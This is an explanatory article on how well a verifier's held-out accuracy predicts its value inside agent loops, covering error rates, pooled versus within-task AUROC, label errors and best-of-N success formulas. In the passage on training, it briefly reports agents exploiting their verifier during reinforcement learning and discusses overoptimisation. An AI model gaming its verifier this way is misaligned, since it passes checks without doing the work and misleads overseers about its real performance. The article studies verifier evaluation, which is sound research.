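# Does a verifier's accuracy on held-out data predict how it performs inside an agent loop?

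## What is a verifier, and what changes when it is placed inside an agent loop?

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a piece of work is correct. The work usually comes from another AI model, and increasingly from agents, which are language models that act on a computer, read the result, and act again until they finish or run out of budget. People cannot check everything agents produce, so developers leave much of the checking to verifiers. They usually choose a verifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct verdicts it gives on a fixed, labelled test set that was not used to build it. They then connect it to the agent so that its verdicts affect what happens next, an arrangement called an agent loop. The question is how well held-out accuracy predicts the verifier's performance in that loop.

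In an invented example, a coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, then hands in a patch, which is a set of edits meant to fix the bug. A second model, the judge, accepts or rejects the patch. This judge assessed 90 of 100 old patches of known quality correctly, which is rather good. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three commercial models as judges of patches from 35 coding agents. For the median agent, the three judges accepted 40% to 66% of the failed patches and rejected 10% to 22% of the good ones.

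### Kinds of verifier

The most direct way to judge a patch is to run it. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark in this field, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with a fixed snapshot of the code. A patch succeeds if it passes the tests for its issue and the regression tests, which check that nothing else broke (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). Unit tests are verifiers too, and they make mistakes, though researchers often treat their results as the truth. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that a strengthened set of tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests, or 18.6%. The stronger tests also make mistakes, sometimes by requiring a detail that isn't in the issue.

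Outside coding, the equivalent is a state check, which looks at what the agent changed in its environment. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a simulated phone on which agents send emails and edit contacts. Its verifier compares those actions with a list that human annotators wrote. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For the wording of a message, the verifier uses a language model to check whether the agent's version is equivalent to the annotators' version.

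A verifier can also be a large language model (LLM) working by itself. This LLM judge reads the work and returns a verdict, a score or a critique. Li's judges read the name of the code repository, the issue and the patch, and returned a verdict with a probability. An LLM judge's scores can be too coarse to separate two candidates. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that a standard judge gave both candidates the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. To reduce such ties, they average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, whereas the usual method keeps only the most likely one.

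Trained reward models learn to judge outputs from labelled examples. In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each school-level maths problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and these were also labelled correct.

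Step-level critics judge work in progress. Some look for the step that contains an error, and others predict whether the run will succeed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic of the second kind on 7,636 steps from agent runs, each labelled with whether the whole run succeeded. Both skills differ from judging a finished answer, so *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy.

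The last kind of verifier is itself an agent. A patch does not include the result of running it, and a log may omit the final state of the files. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic judge as one that runs checks and bases its verdict on the results, whereas an ordinary LLM judge has only the material supplied to it. The reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues could read files, run commands and write their own tests. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) further divides the work among components. One writes the acceptance criteria from the task and its starting conditions, without seeing the agent's account of its own work. Others run the checks, and the verifier marks anything it cannot establish as unverified.

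### The held-out test

To run a held-out test, an evaluator collects finished runs, gets a label for each from a trusted source (tests, experts), and compares the verifier's verdicts with the labels. For a trained verifier, the split between training and test data matters a good deal. Vasudev and colleagues divided their 198 tasks so that no task appeared in both sets, and kept 21 for the final test. If they had divided the data by run instead, the verifier might have seen the same tasks in training and scored well by remembering them.

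Here are the 100 test runs of the imaginary patch judge, which states one of four probabilities and accepts anything above 50%.

| Stated chance that the patch is correct | Verdict | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | accept | 40 | 2 |
| 70% | accept | 8 | 6 |
| 30% | reject | 1 | 12 |
| 5% | reject | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 50 | 50 |

The judge accepts 48 of the 50 correct patches and rejects 42 of the 50 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Its true positive rate, the share of correct work that it accepts, is 96%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong work that it accepts, is 16%. Most of its mistakes are therefore wrong patches that it accepts, which can't be seen from the accuracy alone. A change to a verifier can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other, which is why *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measures false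 rejection and false acceptance separately. Papers often combine the two rates into a single number. The Youden index is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.80 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected. Here those are 96% and 84%, so balanced accuracy is 90% whatever the mix of correct and wrong patches. It equals the plain accuracy only because half the patches in this test set are correct.

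Precision is the share of accepted work that is correct, here 48 out of 56, or 86%. Unlike the two rates, it depends directly on how often the agent succeeds. If the same judge, with the same error rates, checks a weaker agent that gets only 20 patches in 100 right, it will accept about 19 correct patches and 13 wrong ones. Precision drops to 60%, while accuracy barely changes, at 86%. The two measures can also differ widely in practice. On 450 hand-labelled runs from the Meta phone environment, a plain LLM judge agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, but its precision was 53%, so nearly half of what it accepted was wrong. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate (there called recall). For the patch judge with the first agent, F1 is 0.91.

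All of these numbers depend on the judge's threshold for accepting a patch, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the verifier scores a random correct run above a random failed one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a correct and a wrong patch, which give an AUROC of 0.95.

That figure mixes patches for different bugs, though. A judge that gave high scores to every patch for an easy bug could have an AUROC well above 0.5 even if it couldn't tell two patches for the same bug apart. Within-task AUROC avoids this problem by comparing only runs of the same task. Kwok and colleagues report a similar measure, the rate at which their verifier scores a successful run above a failed run of the same task.

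Calibration measures how closely a verifier's stated probabilities match the fraction of runs that are correct. Of the 42 patches that the judge rated at 95%, 40 were correct, which matches the rating. Of the 13 it rated at 30%, only one was correct, so that rating was too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each row by its number of runs, and is about 0.05 here. A verifier can rank runs very well and still be poorly calibrated. Vasudev and colleagues corrected their critic's calibration with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores for each agent by a fitted constant. This changes the stated confidence but not the order of that agent's runs.

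### Four uses, and the cases each one creates

The 100 patches in the test set stay the same whatever verdicts the judge gives, but in a loop, each verdict helps determine which cases come next.

The mildest use of a verifier is picking among finished attempts. In best-of-N, the agent makes N attempts and the system submits the one the verifier prefers; Cobbe and colleagues used 100 attempts per problem. Success is limited by coverage, the chance that at least one of the N attempts is correct. An agent that fixes a bug half the time, with independent attempts, has a coverage of 97% after five tries. The verifier doesn't change the attempts, but its selection means the submitted patches are no longer a random sample of the agent's work. With enough attempts, most submissions come from the top row of the table, so the errors that matter are the wrong patches the verifier rates highest. The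 verifier's choice doesn't affect the outcome when all the attempts succeed or all fail. In the five recorded runs that Sun and colleagues used for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, only 36 tasks had a mix of successes and failures.

Interrupting a run is more invasive. In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, the critic evaluated the agent's latest step, and the system intervened if the estimated chance of failure was above 60%. Under rollback, the system undid the last action and let the agent try again. Under the other scheme, it left the action in place but warned the agent that it would probably fail. Runs lasted at most 15 actions, with at most three interventions.

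When a critic's verdict interrupts a run, nobody sees how that run would have ended otherwise, so the experimenter has to run the same tasks with and without the critic. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of succeeding runs that it causes to fail. Even an accurate critic can do net harm if it causes more runs to fail than it rescues. Interruptions also create new states, in which the agent is retrying a step or reacting to a warning, and a test set recorded from undisturbed runs contains none of these.

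A verifier can also check the work after the agent finishes and send it back for revision. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes this as the same LLM-judge pattern that its customers already use for offline scoring, applied while the agent runs. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a version in which a separate grader compares the result with a written rubric. If the result doesn't meet the rubric, the agent receives the grader's explanation and starts another round. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is 20.

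The two kinds of error have different effects inside the loop. When the patch judge accepts a wrong patch, the agent stops working and the wrong patch is kept. When it rejects a correct one, the agent starts changing code that was fine and may break it. Later patches also respond to the verifier's criticism, so they are a different population from first drafts. An engineer at Anthropic who built such a loop for web design found that the phrase "museum quality" in the grading criteria pushed the designs towards one look. The agent also had the criteria in its prompt, so they shaped the work before the grader evaluated anything.

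The fourth use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. This doesn't require examples of correct solutions. The model that chooses the actions is called the policy. If the patch judge supplies the reward, each wrong patch it accepts makes the policy more likely to produce similar patches in later runs.

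The agent at the end of training is therefore no longer the agent whose patches went into the test set. Data from the current policy, called on-policy data, drift away from the old labelled runs. This difference between test cases and cases in use is called distribution shift, and it can reduce the verifier's accuracy. Overoptimisation is the point at which pushing the verifier's score higher stops improving the true result, or makes it worse. The Meta team saw its agents exploit the verifier during reinforcement learning and added a further check on the messages the agents sent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that the final evaluation is also circular if its judge comes from the same family as the model that supplied the reward.

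### Three senses of "predicts"

Suppose the coding agent solves 50% of its bugs unaided. The gain from a verifier is the percentage of the same bugs the agent solves with the verifier, minus that 50%, with fixes checked by something other than the verifier. In the most demanding sense of "predict", a test score would predict the size of this gain, so that someone could work out from a 90% score that the agent will solve, say, 58% of the bugs. In a weaker sense, the score might predict only whether the verifier helps or hurts, so that one scoring above some level can be expected to help. Or it might predict only which of two verifiers will do better, one that scores 90% or one that scores 85%.

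A reliable forecast of how much each verifier changes the agent's performance would also show which verifier is better and whether either one helps. But the answer to one of those two questions doesn't settle the other. For example, the 90% judge might lower the agent's score by two points and the 85% judge by five. The test set would then have ranked them correctly, but the best decision would still be to use neither. Or both might help, with the 85% judge helping more.

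Which sense of "predict" matters depends on the decision. A team that has already committed to best-of-N and is comparing two judges needs only the ranking. Before letting a critic interrupt a working agent, the team needs the sign, meaning whether the critic helps or hurts. Size matters when the verifier slows the agent down. The verifier that Sun and colleagues built made their agent's runs take roughly ten times as long, and a gain of one point may not justify that. A strong correlation between test scores and results across many verifiers supports a claim about ranking but not about sign, because the correlation could be perfect even if every verifier in the sample made its agent worse.

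## What does a high score on held-out data measure?

A verifier can do well on a held-out test just by recognising which tasks are hard, because the test mostly compares runs of different tasks. A verifier that picks among attempts, however, has to compare runs of the same task.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with a toy case. Half of the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds on them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it succeeds on them 10% of the time. Apart from the task's difficulty, nothing in a run helps predict its result. Suppose a verifier gives every run of an easy task the same high score and every run of a hard task the same low score. Nine in ten successful runs come from easy tasks, and nine in ten failed runs come from hard ones. If we draw one successful and one failed run at random, there is an 81% chance (0.9 ×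 0.9) that the success is from an easy task and the failure from a hard one, so the verifier ranks them correctly. There is a 1% chance of the reverse. In the other 18% of cases the scores tie, and a tie counts half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. This is called the pooled AUROC because it is computed over the runs of all tasks together. Within any single task, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

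Accuracy has the same weakness. If this verifier accepts every run of an easy task and rejects every run of a hard one, its accuracy is 90%, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. By these measures it is as good as the imaginary patch judge in the previous section. But if it gets five patches for the same bug, it will accept all five or none.

This verifier's precision is 90%, so a team could use it to decide which patches a person should look at first, but it is useless for best-of-N. Suppose a second verifier ranks a successful run above a failed one 75% of the time, whether or not the two runs are of the same task. The first verifier scores higher on the pooled test, 0.90 to 0.75, but only the second can help choose between patches for one bug. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) likewise warns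 that pooled AUROC on mixed test data can reverse the order of two methods, much as in Simpson's paradox. So a pooled score can fail to predict even which of two verifiers will be better at best-of-N.

### Difficulty, model and run

Pooled AUROC splits exactly into two parts. If *w* is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs are of the same task, then

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUROC.

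A benchmark usually has hundreds of tasks and only a few runs of each, so *w* is tiny. In Shi and Assunção's test data, 99.66% of the 494,109 pairs paired runs from different issues. With *w* at 0.34%, going from guessing to perfect ranking within every issue would add less than 0.002 to the pooled figure if the cross-issue part stayed the same. In practice, a verifier that got better at telling good runs from bad ones would probably improve on both parts, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

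Their data consist of 3,492 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which seven models attempted each issue once using the same agent software. Of these runs, 994 failed. Their predictors are verifiers of unfinished work. Each reads the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs up to step 10, 20 or 40 and scores how likely the run is to fail. The predictors did not get the issue text or the model's name, and the researchers tested them only on issues absent from their training data. Most were logistic regressions on word frequencies, and a few were fine-tuned copies of a small language model.

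For comparison, Shi and Assunção built scores that ignore the run altogether. The difficulty score is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue. The model score is the acting model's failure rate on the training issues. Here are the AUROCs for the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20:

| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
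|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty and model | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Text predictor, last 8 steps | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Text predictor, all steps so far | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The difficulty score gets 0.92 without looking at any run. The text predictors get about 0.62 overall and 0.60 within an issue, but the last two columns suggest that these scores don't come from spotting bad runs. Each model attempted each issue once, so two runs of the same issue always come from different models, and a predictor can beat 0.5 by recognizing which model produced each run. Shi and Assunção call a pair "consistent" if the failed run came from the model that is weaker overall, and an "upset" if it came from the stronger one. A predictor that detected trouble in the run should beat 0.5 on both kinds.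 The text predictors scored 0.68 to 0.69 on consistent pairs and 0.42 on upsets, so they mostly reproduced the ranking of the models.

Next they added each predictor's score to difficulty and model, to test whether reading the run helped. In all 18 configurations, the change in pooled AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of ±0.02 set in advance. For the predictor that used all the steps so far, the change was −0.001. The predictors also did not help to identify which runs failed among runs on the same issue.

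This limits what a system can gain by retrying after an alarm. In the toy case, 90% of failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only one time in ten. An alarm that goes off on hard tasks flags those failures and misses the ones on easy tasks, which a retry would usually fix. There is also little evidence that switching models would help. At least one of the seven models solved 86.8% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for the best one alone, but chance would produce a gap of about that size. A router that picked a model for each new issue in advance gained only 0.4 points over always using the best one, with an interval that includes zero.

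I don't think this proves that a run contains no useful evidence. The predictors were weak even on the pooled measure, and most were simple text models. The main data come from one benchmark and one agent scaffold, and the runs were unfinished. In a smaller pilot, two older Llama models attempted each of 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs by the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. That leaves a lot for a better verifier to explain, although some of the 42% may be luck that nobody could predict from the early steps.

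### Repeated runs of the same task

Separating the run from the model requires having the same model attempt the same task several times. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed several public collections of such repeated attempts in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. Two issues from the Django project match the toy case almost exactly. One agent solved the first issue in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. Scoring each run by its issue's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs and 0.50 within each issue.

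The same happens with larger sets of runs. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a difficulty score based on past attempts reached an AUROC of 0.945 pooled across tasks but, again, only 0.50 within a task. A predictor that read the runs reached 0.64 pooled and 0.52 within a task after two turns, and 0.75 and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

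Their predictors were also fairly simple, so they tried systems from other groups. One of these, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on new tasks before the agent had taken its first step. There was no run to judge yet, so its predictions could depend only on the task. Its within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

Within-task AUROC can be computed only for tasks that the same model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so these results leave out most of the data. Such tasks made up 22% to 28% of the model–task combinations in the three main collections. The smaller samples also can't rule out a slight signal. One test of the model's internal activations could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not 0.53.

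Information about difficulty helps with a different decision, choosing which tasks to spend tokens on. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens, the system solved 162 tasks when it used difficulty estimates from another model and 53 when it worked through the tasks in order. A high pooled AUROC may be good evidence that a verifier can guide this choice.

### Why the gap varies

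Nearly all pairs contain runs from different tasks, so the gap between the two figures is roughly cross-task AUROC minus within-task AUROC. The gap is wide when tasks differ a lot in difficulty and the verifier has little evidence about how a particular run will end. Perfect verifiers and verifiers that guess at random both have no gap, so it has to be read together with the within-task figure.

The gap depends partly on how much of the work the verifier can see. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published type of probe, a small classifier on a model's internal activations. The probe tries to predict from the first four tokens of a solution whether the answer will be right. It scored 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within a problem. The published experiment had used one attempt per problem, which makes *w* exactly zero, so the pooled figure could not show by itself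 that the probe had learned anything about the attempt.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the change within one system. Its critic estimates the chance that a language model's solution to a maths problem will be correct. After 256 tokens, the critic's overall AUROC was 0.958, but its within-problem ranking, which compares attempts at the same problem, was near chance. By 4,096 tokens the within-problem figure had risen to 0.84. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler signal, the model's own certainty about each token. Information about the question's difficulty appears early in the response, while the weaker information about whether the answer is correct appears mostly near the end.

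Training the verifier also helps. Li and colleagues compared nine versions of their critic from one training run, averaging each version's results over ten versions of the policy. From the weakest critic to the strongest, overall AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 and within-problem AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.842. The within-problem scores reflect a real ability to judge attempts, since ranking attempts by length alone (shorter is better) scored 0.583. Overall AUROC still overstates that ability by more than 0.1.

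The gap is smallest for a verifier of finished software patches. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used 22 runs by one coding agent on each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. A language model had read each whole patch and given it a probability of being correct. Its AUROC was 0.79 when patches from all issues were pooled and 0.75 among patches for the same issue. Difficulty still affected the scores, since an issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it.

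The gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC is not always small, even when a verifier judges finished work. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested low-compute predictors that judge a complete program from a model's probabilities or activations, without running it. When the test programs were in a different language from the training programs, pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81, but within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64.

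The agent's strength also seems to matter. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures within a task were harder to detect in more capable models (correlation −0.66). The predictor's within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only an association, though the same trend appeared within the Llama family. The trend is worrying because people tend to test verifiers on older runs and then use them on newer agents.

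### What "held out" can mean

All of these scores come from held-out data, which means only that the evaluator withheld the data while the verifier was being built. What a score shows depends on how the withheld data differ from the data used to build the verifier.

A random split over runs is the easiest to make and the least informative. It puts runs of the same tasks and by the same agents in both the training and the held-out data, so it tests whether a trained verifier can judge more runs of familiar tasks by familiar agents. Splitting by task is stricter, and both of the coding-agent studies above did this. But it does not remove the difficulty problem, because the signs of a hard task carry over to tasks the verifier has not seen. EarlyEval's 0.72 came from a split by task.

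A test can also use information that won't be available in deployment. Some researchers evaluate a monitor at a fixed fraction of each run, such as after the first quarter, but nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and found an AUROC of 0.63 at the quarter mark, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn where the monitor saw a similar amount of the run.

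New domains are a harder test. Campos and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to predict whether a program was correct. When the training and test programs were in the same programming language, the probe's average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the model's stated confidence. When the test programs were in a new language, the probe lost its advantage and both scored 0.69. On a related task, predicting whether the model's own verdict on a program is right, a probe trained on one benchmark scored below 0.5 on another.

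How different a "new domain" is from the training data depends on who defines it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests guards that check whether an agent's actions comply with a policy. One test set has 187 new scenarios from groups in the training pool, and another, labeled out-of-domain, has 67 scenarios from groups absent from that pool. Both sets come from the same collection of environments and use the same families of policies, so good results on the second set would be weak evidence of how a guard performs on a company's real systems.

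A verifier needs a separate test on new agents, because agents differ in how often they succeed and in the mistakes they make. In Iyengar's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the same original tests let through 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, whose errors were harder to catch. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) tests its verifier of computer-use agents on runs by two agents, which succeed on 55.9% and 22.4% of desktop tasks, and then on a benchmark of Android tasks.

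For verifiers that output a score, setting the accept/reject threshold separately for each agent may be a remedy. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong maths answers from a large and a small Llama model. With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often. When he set the threshold separately for each, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted the large model's wrong answers more often. A verifier's ranking of answers can therefore carry over to a new agent even if its threshold has to be reset.

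The mix of tasks also affects the error rates. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measured 15 verifier models on problems of varying difficulty. The verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but their rate of rejecting wrong answers did not change clearly with difficulty. The same verifier will therefore have a higher true positive rate on an easier test set.

The last kind of split is by policy, where the test runs come from a later version of an agent that is still in training. With this split, it is unclear even what a falling score means. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies verifiers that check only one of several requirements. In one experiment, a model had to solve school maths problems and put the answer in a box, and one verifier checked only for the box. Before training, 42% of outputs had the right format, and the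 box checker's AUROC against full success was 0.92. After training, 98% had the right format and the AUROC was 0.51, although the model succeeded more than twice as often.

The checker still identified unboxed answers almost perfectly, but its score dropped because there were hardly any left. Nearly all the remaining failures were boxed answers with the wrong number. If *q* is the share of failures that already meet the format requirement, even a perfect checker of that requirement has an AUROC of 1 − *q*/2 for predicting full success, which is 0.52 when *q* is near 0.96. If a team responded to the drop by retraining the checker on fresh runs, the training data would contain almost no format errors.

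### Errors in the reference labels

The quality of the test labels limits the accuracy a verifier can show, and in coding benchmarks those labels come from tests that people wrote by hand. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall, and 500 of the remaining tasks were selected to form SWE-bench Verified. A year later, 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

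Mislabelled patches can lower a verifier's measured score. In the study by Shen and colleagues, strengthened tests rejected 18.6% of passing patches. Suppose those patches are wrong, all the other labels are right, and we score verifiers against the original tests. A perfect verifier would reject the 18.6%, so its measured true positive rate would be 81.4% and its measured AUROC would be 0.91. A verifier with a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear to have about 0.70, provided that the mislabelled patches are no harder for it to detect than other wrong ones.

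That proviso probably doesn't hold. An incorrect patch that passes the tests often looks right, so a language model may well accept it too. A verifier that accepts all the mislabelled patches is scored as right on each one, so it can outrank a stricter verifier that correctly rejects them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that where the official tests are too lenient, their own measure counts a rightly stricter verifier as wrong. A larger test set would not help, because the error is in the labels.

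Random label errors would also push within-task AUROC towards 0.5. To test whether such errors explained the poor results above, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues corrupted known fractions of the labels and refitted their predictor. The mislabelling they observed was too rare to hide a within-task AUROC of around 0.6 or to account for the gap. Shi and Assunção excluded two sources of runs because these contained identical transcripts with conflicting labels.

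Zhang and colleagues clean the labels by keeping only tasks that pass a series of checks. For example, the official tests must accept the reference solution, reject some other candidates and give the same result three times, and a person settles every case where the tests contradict the intended label. For SWE-bench Verified, this left 138 tasks. The candidates for these tasks were the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines left out. Their labels are much more reliable than usual, but real agents write patches that are wrong in less obvious ways, so a verifier that does well on these candidates may be less accurate on agents' patches.

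## How well do error rates predict results when a verifier picks among finished attempts?

If the labels are sound and the verifier's error rates hold for attempts at the same task, a short formula converts those rates into a success rate for best-of-N. Iyengar derived it for a system that discards the attempts its verifier rejects and submits one of the accepted attempts at random.

Let *p* be the agent's chance of solving the task in one attempt, *t* the verifier's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and both wrong and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*). So the verifier accepts an attempt with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

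The system succeeds if it has something to submit and that something is correct. If the attempts are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of *N* with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. An accepted attempt is correct with probability *a*/*s*. Choosing at random among several accepted attempts doesn't change this, because it amounts to reading the attempts in random order and submitting the first one that passes. Multiplying the two gives

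success after *N* attempts = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*, the verifier's precision on that task. More attempts cannot raise success above this ceiling. Continuing after the first acceptance is also pointless. In simulations on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, stopping there gave about the same success and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

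A verifier's accuracy doesn't predict the success rate unless we also know how often the agent solves the task. A verifier with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 is 90% accurate on any mix of correct and wrong work. With this verifier, the ceiling is 0.79 if the agent solves the task 30% of the time, and 0.32 if it solves it 5% of the time. In 20 attempts at the harder task, the agent produces on average one correct patch and 19 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts on average 0.9 correct patches and 1.9 wrong ones. Coverage is 64%, but success is only about 31%. That is still six times the agent's success rate without the verifier, so the verifier is well worth having.

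Two verifiers with the same accuracy can also give different results. The table below compares the imaginary patch judge from the first section with two others, for an agent that solves the task 30% of the time. All three would be 90% accurate on a test set where half the attempts are correct and half are wrong.

| Verifier | Accepts correct work | Accepts wrong work | Success, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 20 attempts |
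|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch judge | 96% | 16% | 29% | 46% | 63% | 72% |
| Even-handed | 90% | 10% | 27% | 45% | 64% | 79% |
| Strict | 84% | 4% | 25% | 43% | 66% | 90% |

The lenient patch judge is best with one or two attempts, because a system that rejects a correct patch may have nothing else to submit. By four attempts, the order has reversed. The ceiling depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, which is 6 for the lenient patch judge and 21 for the strict one.

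Iyengar found the same pattern in the SWE-bench Verified patches from the previous section, which a language model had rated. With one run per issue, accepting only patches rated above 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A planner fitted to labelled runs selected no verifier for one run, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

The loss at one attempt comes from submitting nothing, which a system can avoid by submitting a rejected attempt when none is accepted. With that fallback, the verifier helps on any task where *t* is greater than *f*, given at least two attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reached an equivalent result for a system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Rearranged, that result gives a gain of *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s* over a single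 attempt, using 1/*s* attempts on average. The gain has the same sign as *t* − *f*, the Youden index.

It is easy to tell from *t* and *f* whether a verifier helps pick among finished attempts, as long as they are its rates within the task. The toy verifier in the previous section only recognised easy tasks, so *t* equals *f* within any one task and the gain is zero.

### Gains that stall or reverse

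Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this ceiling in coding before anyone used the formula to plan budgets. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, they studied models that retry short programming problems until a program passes the original unit tests, then checked the passing programs with much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass fixed tests, but there are fewer of them. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

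Stroebl and colleagues also penalized mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored 0. With a penalty above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. With a penalty above 1 point, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

On a single task, the formula never gives a lower success rate for more attempts, so the reversal has to come from the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent uses the even-handed verifier and solves half the bugs 30% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If a correct patch counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, an accepted patch is worth +0.59 on average for the easier bugs and −0.36 for the harder ones. Most of the easier bugs have an accepted patch within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from the harder ones. The average value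 per bug peaks at 0.16 with six attempts and falls to 0.12 with twenty.

Averages over tasks mislead even when wrong attempts carry no penalty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark an average of 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

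The verifier's error rates also vary between tasks. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rank answers, each with its rationale, to 15,336 reasoning questions. The judge's within-task AUROC was below 0.5 on the questions where correct answers were rarest, and it rose steadily with the share of attempts that were correct. To check whether the judge did better because it saw more correct answers at once, they repeated the test with exactly two correct and six wrong answers in every set, and the pattern remained. The judge was therefore least reliable on the questions where the ceiling was already lowest, and a single average for *t* and *f* would be too optimistic there.

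A verifier can have the same average AUROC on two sets of answers but very different gains over majority voting, which submits the most common answer and needs no verifier. Ji and colleagues had one judge rank two sets of answers to the same questions, both written by the same model, first with its internal reasoning switched off and then with it on. The judge's mean AUROC was 0.849 on both sets. With 16 answers per question, the judge's top-ranked answer beat voting by 37 points on the set written without reasoning and by 3 points on the other. Most of that difference came from voting, which was 20% accurate on the first set and 62% on the second, while the judge's picks were 58% and 65% accurate. A team that knew only the AUROC could not have predicted either the final accuracy or the gain.

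### Taking the top-scored attempt

Many systems instead submit the attempt with the highest score. The ceiling on their success rate is then the verifier's precision at the very top of its score range, not its average precision among accepted attempts.

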